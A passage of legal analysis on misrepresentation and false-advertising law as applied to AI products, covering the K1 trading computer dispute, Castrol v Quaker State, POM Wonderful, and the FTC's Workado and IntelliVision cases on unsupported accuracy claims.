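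A recording would help in such a dispute, but according to Tactical Law, Oracle forbids customers to record video calls with NetSuite's sales team before they sign. The firm advises customers to take detailed notes of what the sales team promises and to require the team to state which functions already exist and which would need custom work.

### The K1 trading computer

Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) describes the London dispute between Tyndaris and VWM as the first known case of people going to court over investment losses caused by an autonomous machine. Its account draws on the court filings. Raffaele Costa ran Tyndaris, an investment firm. Over lunch in Dubai on 19 March 2017, he told Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire, about a fund that would use AI to manage money without human traders. A computer called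 K1, built by the Austrian company 42.cx, would read news and social media, judge investors' mood and predict how US stock futures would move. Li wrote to Costa that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing".

Over the following months, Costa showed Li backtests in which K1 made double-digit returns. A backtest applies a trading strategy to past market data to see what it would have earned. Tyndaris also said it had tested K1 extensively, both on past data and live, according to *AI-powered investments* (2019), a summary of the two sides' pleadings by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

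A backtest can be calculated correctly and still mislead. Suppose a firm tests 100 worthless strategies over five years, each with an even chance of beating the market in any given year. On average, about three will beat it every year, and the firm can show only those to a client. On the reasoning in *BSkyB*, a manager who presents a backtest may also be representing that someone ran it competently. In the trading computer dispute, the two sides disagreed about how thorough the testing had been.

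Li gave K1 $2.5 billion to trade with, $250 million of it his own and the rest borrowed through Citigroup. The plan was to double the total over time. According to Bloomberg's *'Captain Magic' Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*, trading began on 19 December 2017. On 14 February 2018 K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. News of higher inflation pushed the index down, and the fund sold at its stop-loss, a preset limit on how far a position may fall, losing $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

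The stop-loss was set at 1.4%, or $21 million on $1.5 billion, so it seems to have limited the loss about as intended. The parties disagreed about who should have chosen that level. Li said he had been told that K1 would use its "deep-learning capability" to set the limit each day according to market conditions. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told reporters that K1 only produced signals about investor sentiment and that its designers never meant it to set stop-losses. He had an interest in saying so, because his account left the trading decisions with Tyndaris.

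The parties also disagreed about other parts of the pitch. Li said he had expected K1 to trade at the best moments during the day, but it made at most one trade, in the morning. Costa's lawyers replied that he had described trading on several signals as a later ambition. Li also said Costa had told him that the people building K1 had worked on Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes said none of his scientific advisers had. One of them, Vladimir Arlazarov, had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, but he told Bloomberg he had given only general advice and had not worked on K1.

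Tyndaris sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM, Li's investment company, counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that it had invested because of misrepresentations about K1. Tyndaris denied exaggerating and pointed out that it had never guaranteed a profit. The lack of a guarantee would not have been a complete answer, because a statement about how a machine sets its stop-losses can be false whether or not it makes money.

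The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so the High Court never had to decide how K1 worked, what Tyndaris said about it or what testing Tyndaris had done before marketing it.

Li could point to what a person had told him. Karishma Paroha, a product liability lawyer, asked at the time what would happen when a machine does the selling. A Canadian tribunal answered part of that question in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Deceit would be harder to prove in England, where under *Veranova* a claimant must identify one dishonest individual in the company.

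### AI deliveries in 2025 and 2026

There are still few rulings on failed AI deliveries between businesses. *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that a Catholic health system sued a San Francisco healthcare technology company in April 2026 over a projected $32 million agreement. The health system alleges that the company broke its promise to bring the system's data together on one platform. So far this is only a complaint, and the reported claim is for breach of contract, which a court could decide without asking whether anyone lied in the sales pitch.

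The closest thing to a ruling concerns an investment. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a fraud case in which Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, granted partial summary judgment. On Bloomberg Law's reading, a company that falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment can be liable for fraudulent inducement. Beeler similarly distinguished NetSuite's existing features from hoped-for ones. A software buyer could make the same argument, but would still have to deal with any non-reliance clause it had signed.

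In February 2026, litigators at the law firm Loeb & Loeb advised companies to test software, especially its AI features, rigorously before signing (*Key Takeaways from AI Implementation Dispute Resolution Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit*). This is sensible, but a buyer that has tested the software on its own invoices will find it harder to convince a court that it relied on the seller's 98% figure.

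## Castrol v. Quaker State and POM Wonderful: when an advertisement says tests prove it

The contract terms that limited Grouse River's claims are no defense against a competitor or a regulator, because neither has signed the contract. Both can challenge an advertisement, and their task is easier if the advertiser cites tests. An advertisement that says tests or studies prove something makes what lawyers call an establishment claim. Two American appeals courts have explained what the evidence behind such a claim must show, one in a case about motor oil and the other in a case about pomegranate juice.

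### Suing a rival over its advertising

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute, lets a company sue a rival that misrepresents the nature, characteristics or qualities of anyone's products in commercial advertising, if the falsehood is likely to hurt the company's business. The company does not have to prove that the rival meant to deceive. Customers cannot sue under this section, because courts require plaintiffs to have a commercial interest at stake.

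If an advertisement is literally false, the court can ban it without any evidence of how the public understood it. If it is true but misleading, the plaintiff needs such evidence, usually a survey. *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016) reprints a case that Pizza Hut lost because it lacked good evidence of this kind. The appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but that comparative advertisements about sauce and dough gave it a factual and misleading meaning. Pizza Hut had no good evidence that this meaning affected anyone's choice of pizza. In one of Papa John's studies, 48% of respondents said it had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might have formed that opinion by eating the pizza.

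### Faster oil and engine wear

In November 1991 Quaker State began running a television commercial for its 10W-30 motor oil. The voiceover said that up to half of all engine wear can happen at startup, and that "tests prove" Quaker State protected better then than any other leading 10W-30 oil. A bar graph showed Quaker State's oil reaching the parts of a Chrysler engine faster than four competitors, including Castrol. Castrol sued the next month.

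Rohm and Haas, which made the additive that helped Quaker State's oil flow quickly, had run the tests in 1987 and 1991. In 1991 it measured how long oil took to reach the distant parts of a very cold engine, but it did not measure wear. Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds, and the four competing oils took between 430 and 510.

Rohm and Haas measured engine wear in 1987 by checking how much metal debris was in the oil. Quaker State's oil reached engine parts as much as 100 seconds sooner than a generic competitor, yet after 64 starts there was no significant difference in wear. The technicians suspected that oil left over from the previous run was protecting the engine until the new oil arrived. They burned off the leftover oil between starts and repeated the test, but still found no significant difference.

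Quaker State had good evidence of faster flow but none of better protection. Its expert witness, Elmer Klaus, argued that faster flow must mean less wear, because leftover oil thins as the engine heats up and the engine then wears until new oil arrives. Castrol's three experts replied that the leftover oil protects the engine until new oil arrives, whichever 10W-30 is used. The trial judge believed Castrol's experts and found that "residual oil holds the fort". Klaus received research money from Quaker State or an industry association it belonged to, and he had reached his conclusion before he knew about the 1987 tests.

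In *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corp.* (1992), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the ban on the commercial. It explained that if an advertiser simply says its product is better, the plaintiff must prove that the product is equal or inferior. If the advertiser states or implies that tests prove the claim, the plaintiff need only show that the tests do not establish it. The plaintiff can do this by showing that the tests are too unreliable to support a conclusion with reasonable certainty, or that they measure something other than what the advertisement claims, even if they are reliable. Castrol won on the second ground, so the court did not have to decide how reliable the flow tests were.

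Quaker State argued that the trial judge had wrongly shifted the burden of proof to it. The appeals court disagreed. The advertiser only has to identify its tests, and the plaintiff must then prove that those tests do not establish the advertised claim, even when combined with any expert reasoning the advertiser offers.

Castrol had a heavier burden of proof in another case in Beebe's casebook, which a different appeals court decided in 1993. Pennzoil had advertised, without mentioning tests, that its oil "outperforms any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown". Castrol therefore had to prove the claim itself false, and it did so at trial. Viscosity is an oil's resistance to flow, and an engine needs its oil to stay thick enough under stress. Pennzoil relied on a test in which its oil lost a smaller percentage of its viscosity, but an oil that starts out thin can lose a smaller percentage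 and still end up thinner. The court preferred two measures of whether oil stays thick enough. The companies agreed that Pennzoil's oil was no better on one, and Castrol's oils did better on the other.

The order against Quaker State also banned superiority claims that did not mention tests. The appeals court relied on the 1987 report for this part of the order, accepting it as evidence that the oil gave no better protection. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because an experiment that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The evidence about leftover oil supports the court's conclusion by explaining why there would be no difference. The ban was preliminary. Castrol had shown that it would probably win, and Quaker State could ask the court to lift the ban if better tests appeared.

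### Pomegranate juice and disease

POM Wonderful sells pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 its owners, Stewart and Lynda Resnick, and their companies had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred pomegranate studies. Between 2003 and 2010 POM advertised some of the results as evidence that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC filed a complaint in 2010, and the federal appeals court in Washington described the studies in detail in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2015).

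| What POM advertised | The study | What POM left out |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% decrease in arterial plaque | 10 patients drank juice for a year; 9 others did not | Two larger trials against a placebo, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference |
| A 17% improvement in blood flow to the heart | 45 patients, half-year results never collected because the planned 12-month trial stopped after three | Two of the three blood flow measures showed no significant difference, and the placebo group had worse blood flow at the start |
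| Slower progression of prostate cancer | 46 men who had already had treatment; no control group | The treatment commonly has this effect with or without juice |
| A 50% better chance of improved erections | 53 men, who drank juice for four weeks and a placebo for four | A validated 15-question scale showed no significant difference |

The 50% figure came from a single unvalidated question, on which 47% of the men reported an improvement with juice and 32% with the placebo. If juice made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. For the result on the validated scale, that probability was 72%.

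The FTC distinguishes an efficacy claim ("this juice prevents heart disease") from an establishment claim ("studies have shown that this juice prevents heart disease"). An efficacy claim needs a reasonable basis, which the FTC judges by factors such as the type of product and the harm a false claim would do. For an establishment claim, the advertiser must have the proof it says it has. If it cites a particular kind of evidence, it must have that kind. If it says only that something is "medically proven", it must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field.

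The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and treats it as making a claim if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take it that way. An advertiser can mention a study without claiming proof, for example by describing the study in enough detail for readers to judge its results. POM instead presented its results as convincing, using medical symbols, references to journals and the millions it had spent on research. A 2010 advertisement in Playboy called POM's studies "preliminary" and "promising", but the FTC found that a positive word like "promising" was not a disclaimer, and the court agreed.

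It also accepted that POM needed a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides which patients get the product. The groups are then alike in other ways, so a difference in outcome is probably due to the product. Ideally, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting it. Medical experts testified that their fields would not accept a claim to treat or prevent disease without a randomized controlled trial. The prostate study, for example, had no comparison group, so nobody could tell the effect of the juice from the effect of the surgery.

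POM objected that it is hard to disguise a fruit and that trials are expensive. The court pointed out that POM had already run several placebo trials of its juice. POM needed trials because of the claims it had chosen to make. If a trial cost too much, it could make a weaker claim and clearly disclose the limits of its evidence.

POM had experts who thought randomized trials unnecessary, but the court would not weigh their views against those of the FTC's experts. It asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, though it added that it would have reached the same conclusion on its own review for the 19 advertisements that an FTC administrative judge had found deceptive. The FTC also did not have to prove dishonesty like Galloway's at EDS. POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that the FTC had not proved he knew the advertisements were misleading. The court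 held that knowledge was irrelevant because the FTC was seeking only an order about future conduct, not money.

The FTC lost on one point, the number of trials its order required. The order barred POM from claiming that any product treated or prevented any disease unless it had two randomized trials, and the court reduced this to one. The US Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, but a restriction on future advertising must reasonably fit the aim of preventing deception. The court reasoned that even if POM had a large, flawless trial that every expert accepted, backed by years of other research, the order would have barred it from telling consumers about the result without calling the evidence inconclusive. The FTC's own experts had said that one trial could be enough for the prostate and erectile claims. The FTC cited earlier orders requiring two trials, but most of its recent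 examples were consent orders, which the court found of little help because they contained no reasoning. The court left the FTC free to require two trials where it could justify them.

### A benchmark score as proof

Both courts asked whether the test supported the advertisement's claim as a reasonable reader would understand it. An accurate test result is not enough if that reader takes the claim to mean more than the test supports.

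Suppose the company's invoice software scores 98% on a benchmark of 500 clean scans, and its closest rival's scores 97%. If the rival sues for false advertising, what it must prove depends on how the company's ads use the result.

| Advertisement | What the rival must show |
|---|---|
| "Scored 98%" on the named benchmark | That the score is wrong, or that the sentence misleads buyers |
| "Benchmark results prove it reads invoices better than any leading rival" | That the results do not establish this |
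| "Reads invoices better than any leading rival" | That at least one leading rival is as good |
| "The smartest invoice assistant on the planet" | The rival has no case, because this is puffery |

A bare score is the safest factual claim. In March 2026 a New York federal judge ended a suit over a fire shutter maker's claim that its products met flame and heat testing standards, finding the claim "literally true" (Capriel, 2026, *Fire Shutter Maker Beats Rival's False Ad Suit Over Certification*). But an AI company may move from the third row of the table to the second without using the word "prove", because the rule in *Castrol* also covers advertisers who only imply that they have tests. A bar chart of scores beside the slogan might be enough to imply this.

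The rival could attack the claim in the second row by arguing that the results are unreliable. The two products differ by only five invoices. If two equally good products each read 500 invoices, a gap of at least that size would appear about one time in three. The results would also be unreliable if the company had trained its model on the benchmark's invoices, or had given its own model several attempts and the rival's only one.

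Or the rival could accept the scores but argue that results on clean scans are weak evidence of how well the product reads the crumpled receipts and phone photographs that customers submit. This objection is more serious for claims about general abilities. A developer might advertise that a top score on a medical licensing exam proves that its model diagnoses patients better than any other. An expert could testify that doctors who know more make better diagnoses, which is plausible, as Klaus's theory was. The rival would look for the developer's equivalent of the 1987 wear tests, perhaps an internal trial in which models with higher exam scores did no better with patients.

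An AI developer could also make omissions like POM's. If it leads on one coding benchmark and trails on four others, it might publish only the first score under the headline "the best AI for programming". The score would be accurate, but the FTC could ask how readers would have judged the claim if they had seen the other four.

The Lanham Act covers only commercial advertising and promotion, so some evaluation reports may fall outside it. But courts can read that phrase broadly. *Elsevier's "peer review" claims are commercial advertising, but not shown false*, a case note on a law blog, reports that in October 2026 a North Carolina federal judge treated a scientific publisher's statements that its articles were "peer reviewed" as commercial advertising. The plaintiff lost because it could not show that the statements were false. A developer that promotes a model as independently evaluated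 makes a similar claim.

### When experts disagree about the test

Cardiologists and urologists could tell the FTC what they would accept as proof, but AI researchers don't agree on what would prove that a model is good at programming or medicine in general. A court would therefore probably hear experts on both sides. A 2026 dispute between two drug companies suggests how such a case might go.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had announced that patients on its prostate cancer drug had a 51% lower risk of death than patients on Bayer's. The figure came from an observational study of past patient records, not a randomized trial. Bayer argued that doctors had tended to give its drug to sicker patients. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Bayer can’t enjoin J&J’s cancer superiority claims by showing methodological disputes* that the New York court refused in April to ban the claims. Bayer's experts had no data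 showing that its patients were sicker, and Bayer had used the same records and the same way of reporting results in its own research. J&J had described the study and its limits accurately.

The audience mattered too. About 92% of J&J's patients survived the study period, against about 86% of Bayer's. Bayer feared that people would take "51%" to mean a much wider gap, but the court found that J&J was addressing doctors, who would know the figure was relative. Doctors would also understand that an observational study cannot really show that a drug "reduces" deaths, although "is associated with" fewer deaths would have been more accurate. Relative and absolute figures often differ this way in software, where a vendor whose product's accuracy rises from 96% to 98% can truthfully say it has cut errors in half.

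The court also discussed *ONY*, an earlier New York appeals decision under which a rival cannot sue over a conclusion on a matter of genuine scientific disagreement if the speaker drew it from non-fraudulent data and described the data and methods accurately. The judge declined to decide how far this protection extends beyond scientific publishing, because Bayer would have lost anyway. A developer that publishes its test conditions and limits its conclusions accordingly therefore has a good defense, but that defense would be weaker for a slogan aimed at the general public, who cannot be expected to read an appendix on methods.

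### Suits between AI companies

No court appears to have ruled on whether one AI company's benchmark claim was false advertising against another. The best-known recent dispute between AI rivals involved OpenEvidence and Doximity, which both sell AI tools to doctors. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* reports that OpenEvidence accused Doximity in June 2025 of targeting its source code, and that two competitors accused OpenEvidence in November 2025 of "deceit, harassment and defamation". OpenEvidence and Doximity settled their lawsuits against each other in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

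Other software companies do use the Lanham Act. Bloomberg Government's *ChowNow’s False Advertising Claims Against Rival Move Forward* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a California federal court let ChowNow, which sells software to restaurants, pursue some of its false advertising claims against its competitor Owner.com. This was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

An AI company bringing such a suit in California would also face a May 2026 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a divided panel held that a company cannot sue under the Lanham Act over a false claim to have been first to market, because the claim does not misrepresent the product's own qualities. In that circuit, a developer that falsely claimed to have launched the first AI invoice reader would probably not be liable to a competitor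 under the Act. Falsely claiming to have the first invoice reader to score 98% would be riskier, because that is also a claim about what the software can do.

To recover damages for a claim that is misleading but not literally false, a plaintiff must also prove that the claim actually deceived customers, and it can be hard to trace lost sales to one advertisement. Bayer's experience may also deter AI developers from suing, because a company that chooses its benchmarks and test settings as freely as its rivals do would have to defend its own tables in court.

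## Workado and IntelliVision: accuracy figures that the tests did not support

A company that sues a rival over an accuracy figure has to show that the figure is wrong or that the tests behind it prove something else, but the FTC can ask the advertiser for its evidence. If the advertiser had none when it published the claim, the claim was unlawful, even if it turns out to be true. In 2024 and 2025 the FTC applied this rule to IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Outsiders had already tested the technology behind both products, and the results were publicly available online.

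### The deception test and the reasonable basis rule

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as doctors or children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. A claim is not deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it, for example by thinking that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark.

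The FTC is slower to act over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Many AI products are harder to judge. People use an AI-text detector because they can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the text, so they may never find out that the detector's answers are wrong.

The requirement to hold evidence comes from a 1972 case about a sunburn product. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had claimed that the product would anesthetize the nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC declared that a company needs support for such a claim before making it. The FTC reasoned that, in fairness, a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" to learn whether a product works, a passage quoted in BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021). A manufacturer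 can test a product once for everybody, whereas each customer would have to buy it to find out. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, emphasized that an unsupported claim broke the law whether or not it was true.

How much evidence counts as a reasonable basis depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
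- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The factors can conflict. A false claim about a heart drug could kill people, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. If the tests are very expensive and a true claim would help buyers, the FTC may accept weaker evidence, since otherwise the information might never reach them.

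In a 1984 policy statement the FTC tied the rule to deception. It reasoned that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would take the claim less seriously if they knew there was none. The judge in *BSkyB v EDS* reasoned similarly about a delivery date. But Sky had to prove what EDS had implied in the circumstances of that bid, and it escaped the liability cap only because an EDS manager had been dishonest. The FTC presumes this implication for every objective claim, and even an honest advertiser can break the rule.

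In the earlier example, a marketing manager invents a 98% accuracy figure for the company's invoice software, and a later test finds that the software is 98% accurate. A customer would have little loss to sue over, but in the FTC's view the company broke the law on the day it published the figure. The FTC would probably not bring a case, though the company could not insist on this leniency. The 1984 statement allows the FTC to consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was and how broad an order should be, and it acknowledges that a case is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true.

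### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, offered a tool that colored each sentence of a text red, orange or green according to how "robotic" it sounded. The facts that follow come mainly from the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, and they are allegations. The tool was free for limited use, and between September 2023 and August 2024 Workado also sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. Its website claimed that the tool could predict "with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", covering text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also claimed that Workado had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. (The same website promised that a paid version could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".)

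Workado had not built or trained the model, but had taken it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had made it for an undergraduate thesis about detecting AI-written text in academic work. Their *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* describes 12 detectors, some trained on introductions to Wikipedia articles, some on research abstracts and some on both. Workado's model was trained only on abstracts, half written by human researchers and half by ChatGPT. Its claim about Wikipedia would have been nearer the truth if it had used one of the detectors trained on Wikipedia text.

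The students tested the detector on texts that they had not used in training, and published the results.

| What the detector had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Research abstracts, by people and by ChatGPT | About 98% correct |
| Non-academic texts, by people and by AI | 74.5% correct at best |
| Non-academic texts by AI only | 53.2% caught |

Workado relied on the first row, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. It ran no tests of its own on that kind of text. The students also had not trained the detector on text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

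The second and third rows measure different things. Suppose the detector judges 1,000 non-academic texts, half of them written by AI. If it catches 53.2% of the AI texts, it gets 266 of those 500 right. To be right on 745 texts overall, it must also clear 479 of the 500 human texts, so it wrongly flags about 4% of them. This assumes that both results come from the same test and that the test had equal numbers of AI and human texts, which the FTC did not specify. If so, the detector's most common mistake was to miss AI text. But the FTC also mentioned the harm to a student wrongly accused of cheating, and at a 4% error rate, a teacher who checked 100 honest essays would have accused about four students.

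The FTC was careless with these figures too. When it announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content", and Chris Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, called the product no better than a coin toss. That comparison overlooks the fact that a coin would also flag half of all human writing as AI-written. The complaint is more careful and limits the comparison to people checking AI-written marketing text.

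The accuracy that customers get depends on what they submit. Suppose (the mix is invented) that they submit only AI-written texts, 20% of them academic and 80% general. If the detector catches 98% of the academic texts and 53% of the general ones, its expected accuracy is

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 53% = 62%

If people wrote half the texts in each group, the right figure for general text is 74.5%, and the same calculation gives 79%. Either way, Workado could have honestly advertised 98% only if nearly all its customers had submitted research abstracts.

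The FTC did not go through the Pfizer factors in its complaint, but Workado would have had little to argue under them. The claim was a precise number about the product's central function. A student could lose a degree, or a journalist a commission, because of a wrong answer. Testing would have been cheap. The company could have collected a few hundred blog posts from before ChatGPT existed, had several chatbots write a few hundred more, and run them all through its tool.

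The FTC charged that Workado's 98% accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked substantiation for it at the time. The FTC could therefore win without proving the detector's true accuracy, which would have been difficult without knowing what mixture of texts Workado's customers submitted.

### IntelliVision, count by count

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and system integrators. Its parent company built the software into home security panels that unlock when they recognize a resident's face. In December 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against IntelliVision and a settlement, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.* The complaint's three counts cover four kinds of claim.

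IntelliVision told trade customers in presentations that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which tests them and publishes the results. As of 19 December 2023, none of the algorithms was among the 100 best by false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to recognize that two pictures show the same person. On a home security panel, a false non-match keeps a resident out, while the opposite error, a false match, lets a stranger in. Developers can reduce either error by changing how alike two faces must be to count as a match, but this increases the other, so NIST compares algorithms at the same false match rate.

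Few buyers would take "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" to include a product that a hundred others had beaten. IntelliVision might still have argued that "one of the highest" is vague, or that 101st place out of several hundred is good. The FTC did not say how many algorithms were tested or how far IntelliVision trailed the leaders. The buyers were businesses, which could have looked up the ranking themselves, but under the 1983 statement a seller can break the law if its first contact with a buyer is deceptive, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

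IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces from around the world. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. Varying the angle or lighting of a photograph is a normal technique that helps software recognize the same person in different conditions, but it adds no information about what other people look like. The website also mentioned training on "millions of images", which the variants might have made true, but the FTC's charge concerned the claim about "faces".

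Both of these claims are in the first count, which alleges simply that they were false. In the other two counts, the FTC used the same either-or wording as in Workado.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had zero gender or racial bias. According to the FTC, NIST's tests showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. NIST has found that many facial recognition algorithms produce more false matches for people from West and East Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe, and more for women than for men. IntelliVision had no tests to show that its software was an exception.

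It isn't obvious that different error rates amount to bias. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the next year, supported the complaint but declined to endorse any definition of bias. He wrote that the term might refer to what the developers intended, or to how carefully they avoided creating disparities during training. He added that a disparity might reflect a real difference that would be impossible or uneconomical to remove. Ferguson considered the question open to philosophical and political dispute.

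IntelliVision used the word "bias" without defining it, so in Ferguson's view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One is that the software has equal false positive and false negative rates for men and women and for people of different races, but its rates differed.

Suppose a face lock performs as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to recognize a resident | 2% | 2% |
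| Opens for a stranger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

If bias means keeping one group out of their homes more often, this lock has none. A woman who lives alone may care more about the second row. On Ferguson's reasoning, a company that advertised the lock as free of gender bias would be liable for her interpretation. It could avoid the problem by advertising the first row: "In our tests the lock failed to recognize 2% of men and 2% of women." That claim is less impressive, but the company can prove it. (It would be wise to mention strangers as well, because a buyer might assume that the lock is equally good at keeping them out.)

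The word "zero" is a separate problem because a test can establish only that any difference is smaller than some amount. Even if a lock works equally well for everyone, a test of a few thousand people will show small differences by chance.

IntelliVision claimed that nobody could trick its software with a picture or video of a resident. The FTC alleged that the company's testing was not sufficient to support such an unqualified claim, and had not checked whether the technology worked equally well for different groups of people. Almost no amount of testing could show that a system is impossible to trick. If a company holds 300 photographs up to a camera and none of them unlocks the door, it has good evidence that fewer than one photograph in 100 would work, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time. But some photographs might still work, and a burglar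 can try repeatedly.

### What counts as acceptable testing

The settlements bar IntelliVision from making unsupported claims about facial recognition and Workado from making them about AI detectors. The final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* requires "competent and reliable testing". This testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the area, be "conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons", and be "generally accepted by experts in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results".

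The definition in the FTC's Workado order (*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*) is nearly the same, with two differences. Workado may rely on evidence other than tests, unless professionals in the field would expect scientific evidence. The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence. Under this second requirement, Workado could not pick the best row from the students' results and ignore the rest, which is roughly what the court faulted POM Wonderful for doing with its juice studies.

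Neither order names a particular test, sample size or acceptable margin of error. The FTC leaves these to the profession, which works well for facial recognition, where NIST runs a public test that the industry uses. This approach would be much less helpful to a developer that wanted to advertise its chatbot as a good doctor.

The record-keeping terms give a better idea of what the FTC looks for. For any claim about its detectors, Workado must keep documents on:

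- the testing protocols and the reasons for choosing the metrics
- the test data, its sources and how many examples of each category it contains
- how the company processed the test data, and how this differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suits the expected use of the product
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer

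The requirement about expected use directly addresses the allegations against Workado, since the company could not have convincingly explained in writing why research abstracts were the right test for marketing copy. The IntelliVision order requires a record of the number of images, the number of different people in them and any technique used to modify the images, so anyone checking the records could see whether the company had again counted variants of an image as different people. Both companies must also keep evidence that contradicts their claims for five years after they last make those claims.

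The Workado order requires the company to have adequate evidence each time it repeats its accuracy claim. The evidence has to be timely, so a 2023 test on ChatGPT's writing would not support a claim about the chatbots of 2026. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interpreted the order to mean that the company must repeat its tests and update its software every time it makes a claim, but the order requires neither. Workado could comply without new tests if it stopped advertising its accuracy.

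The orders do not require independent testing. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require outside testing of Workado's detector. The FTC declined because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

The public may not see the evidence either. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's official analysis of the proposed order, described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although it still refers to a provision called "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The FTC can demand the records on ten days' notice, but customers who want to know how Workado tested its detector have to ask the company.

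Subscribers get an email that the FTC drafted. In it, Workado writes, "The FTC says we didn’t have proof to back up those claims", and adds that it has stopped making the claims. The email doesn't include the detector's actual accuracy.

### What the settlements left open

Neither company admitted or denied the allegations, and no judge examined them. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is far short of a finding. So nobody has decided whether Workado's detector was 53%, 74.5% or some other percentage accurate for its customers, or what "zero bias" means. The orders also don't establish how far a company may rely on tests published by the maker of its AI model. Workado's alleged mistake was to use results for the wrong kind of text, and the IntelliVision order expressly allows the company to use competent third-party testing.

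The orders last 20 years, but the FTC can set them aside sooner. In December 2025 the FTC did so with a 2024 consent order against another AI company, Rytr, after deciding that its complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act. But that order concerned what customers might do with a writing tool. The rule against unsupported accuracy claims seems more secure, because the commissioners approved the IntelliVision settlement 5–0 under a Democratic chair and the Workado settlement 3–0 under a Republican one.

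### Money after AMG Capital

Neither order required any payment. For decades the FTC had recovered money from first-time offenders mainly under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). That section lets the FTC seek a permanent injunction directly in federal court, and courts had read it as also allowing them to order refunds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) ended the practice. A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies had made payday loans on allegedly deceptive terms, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, subject to conditions.

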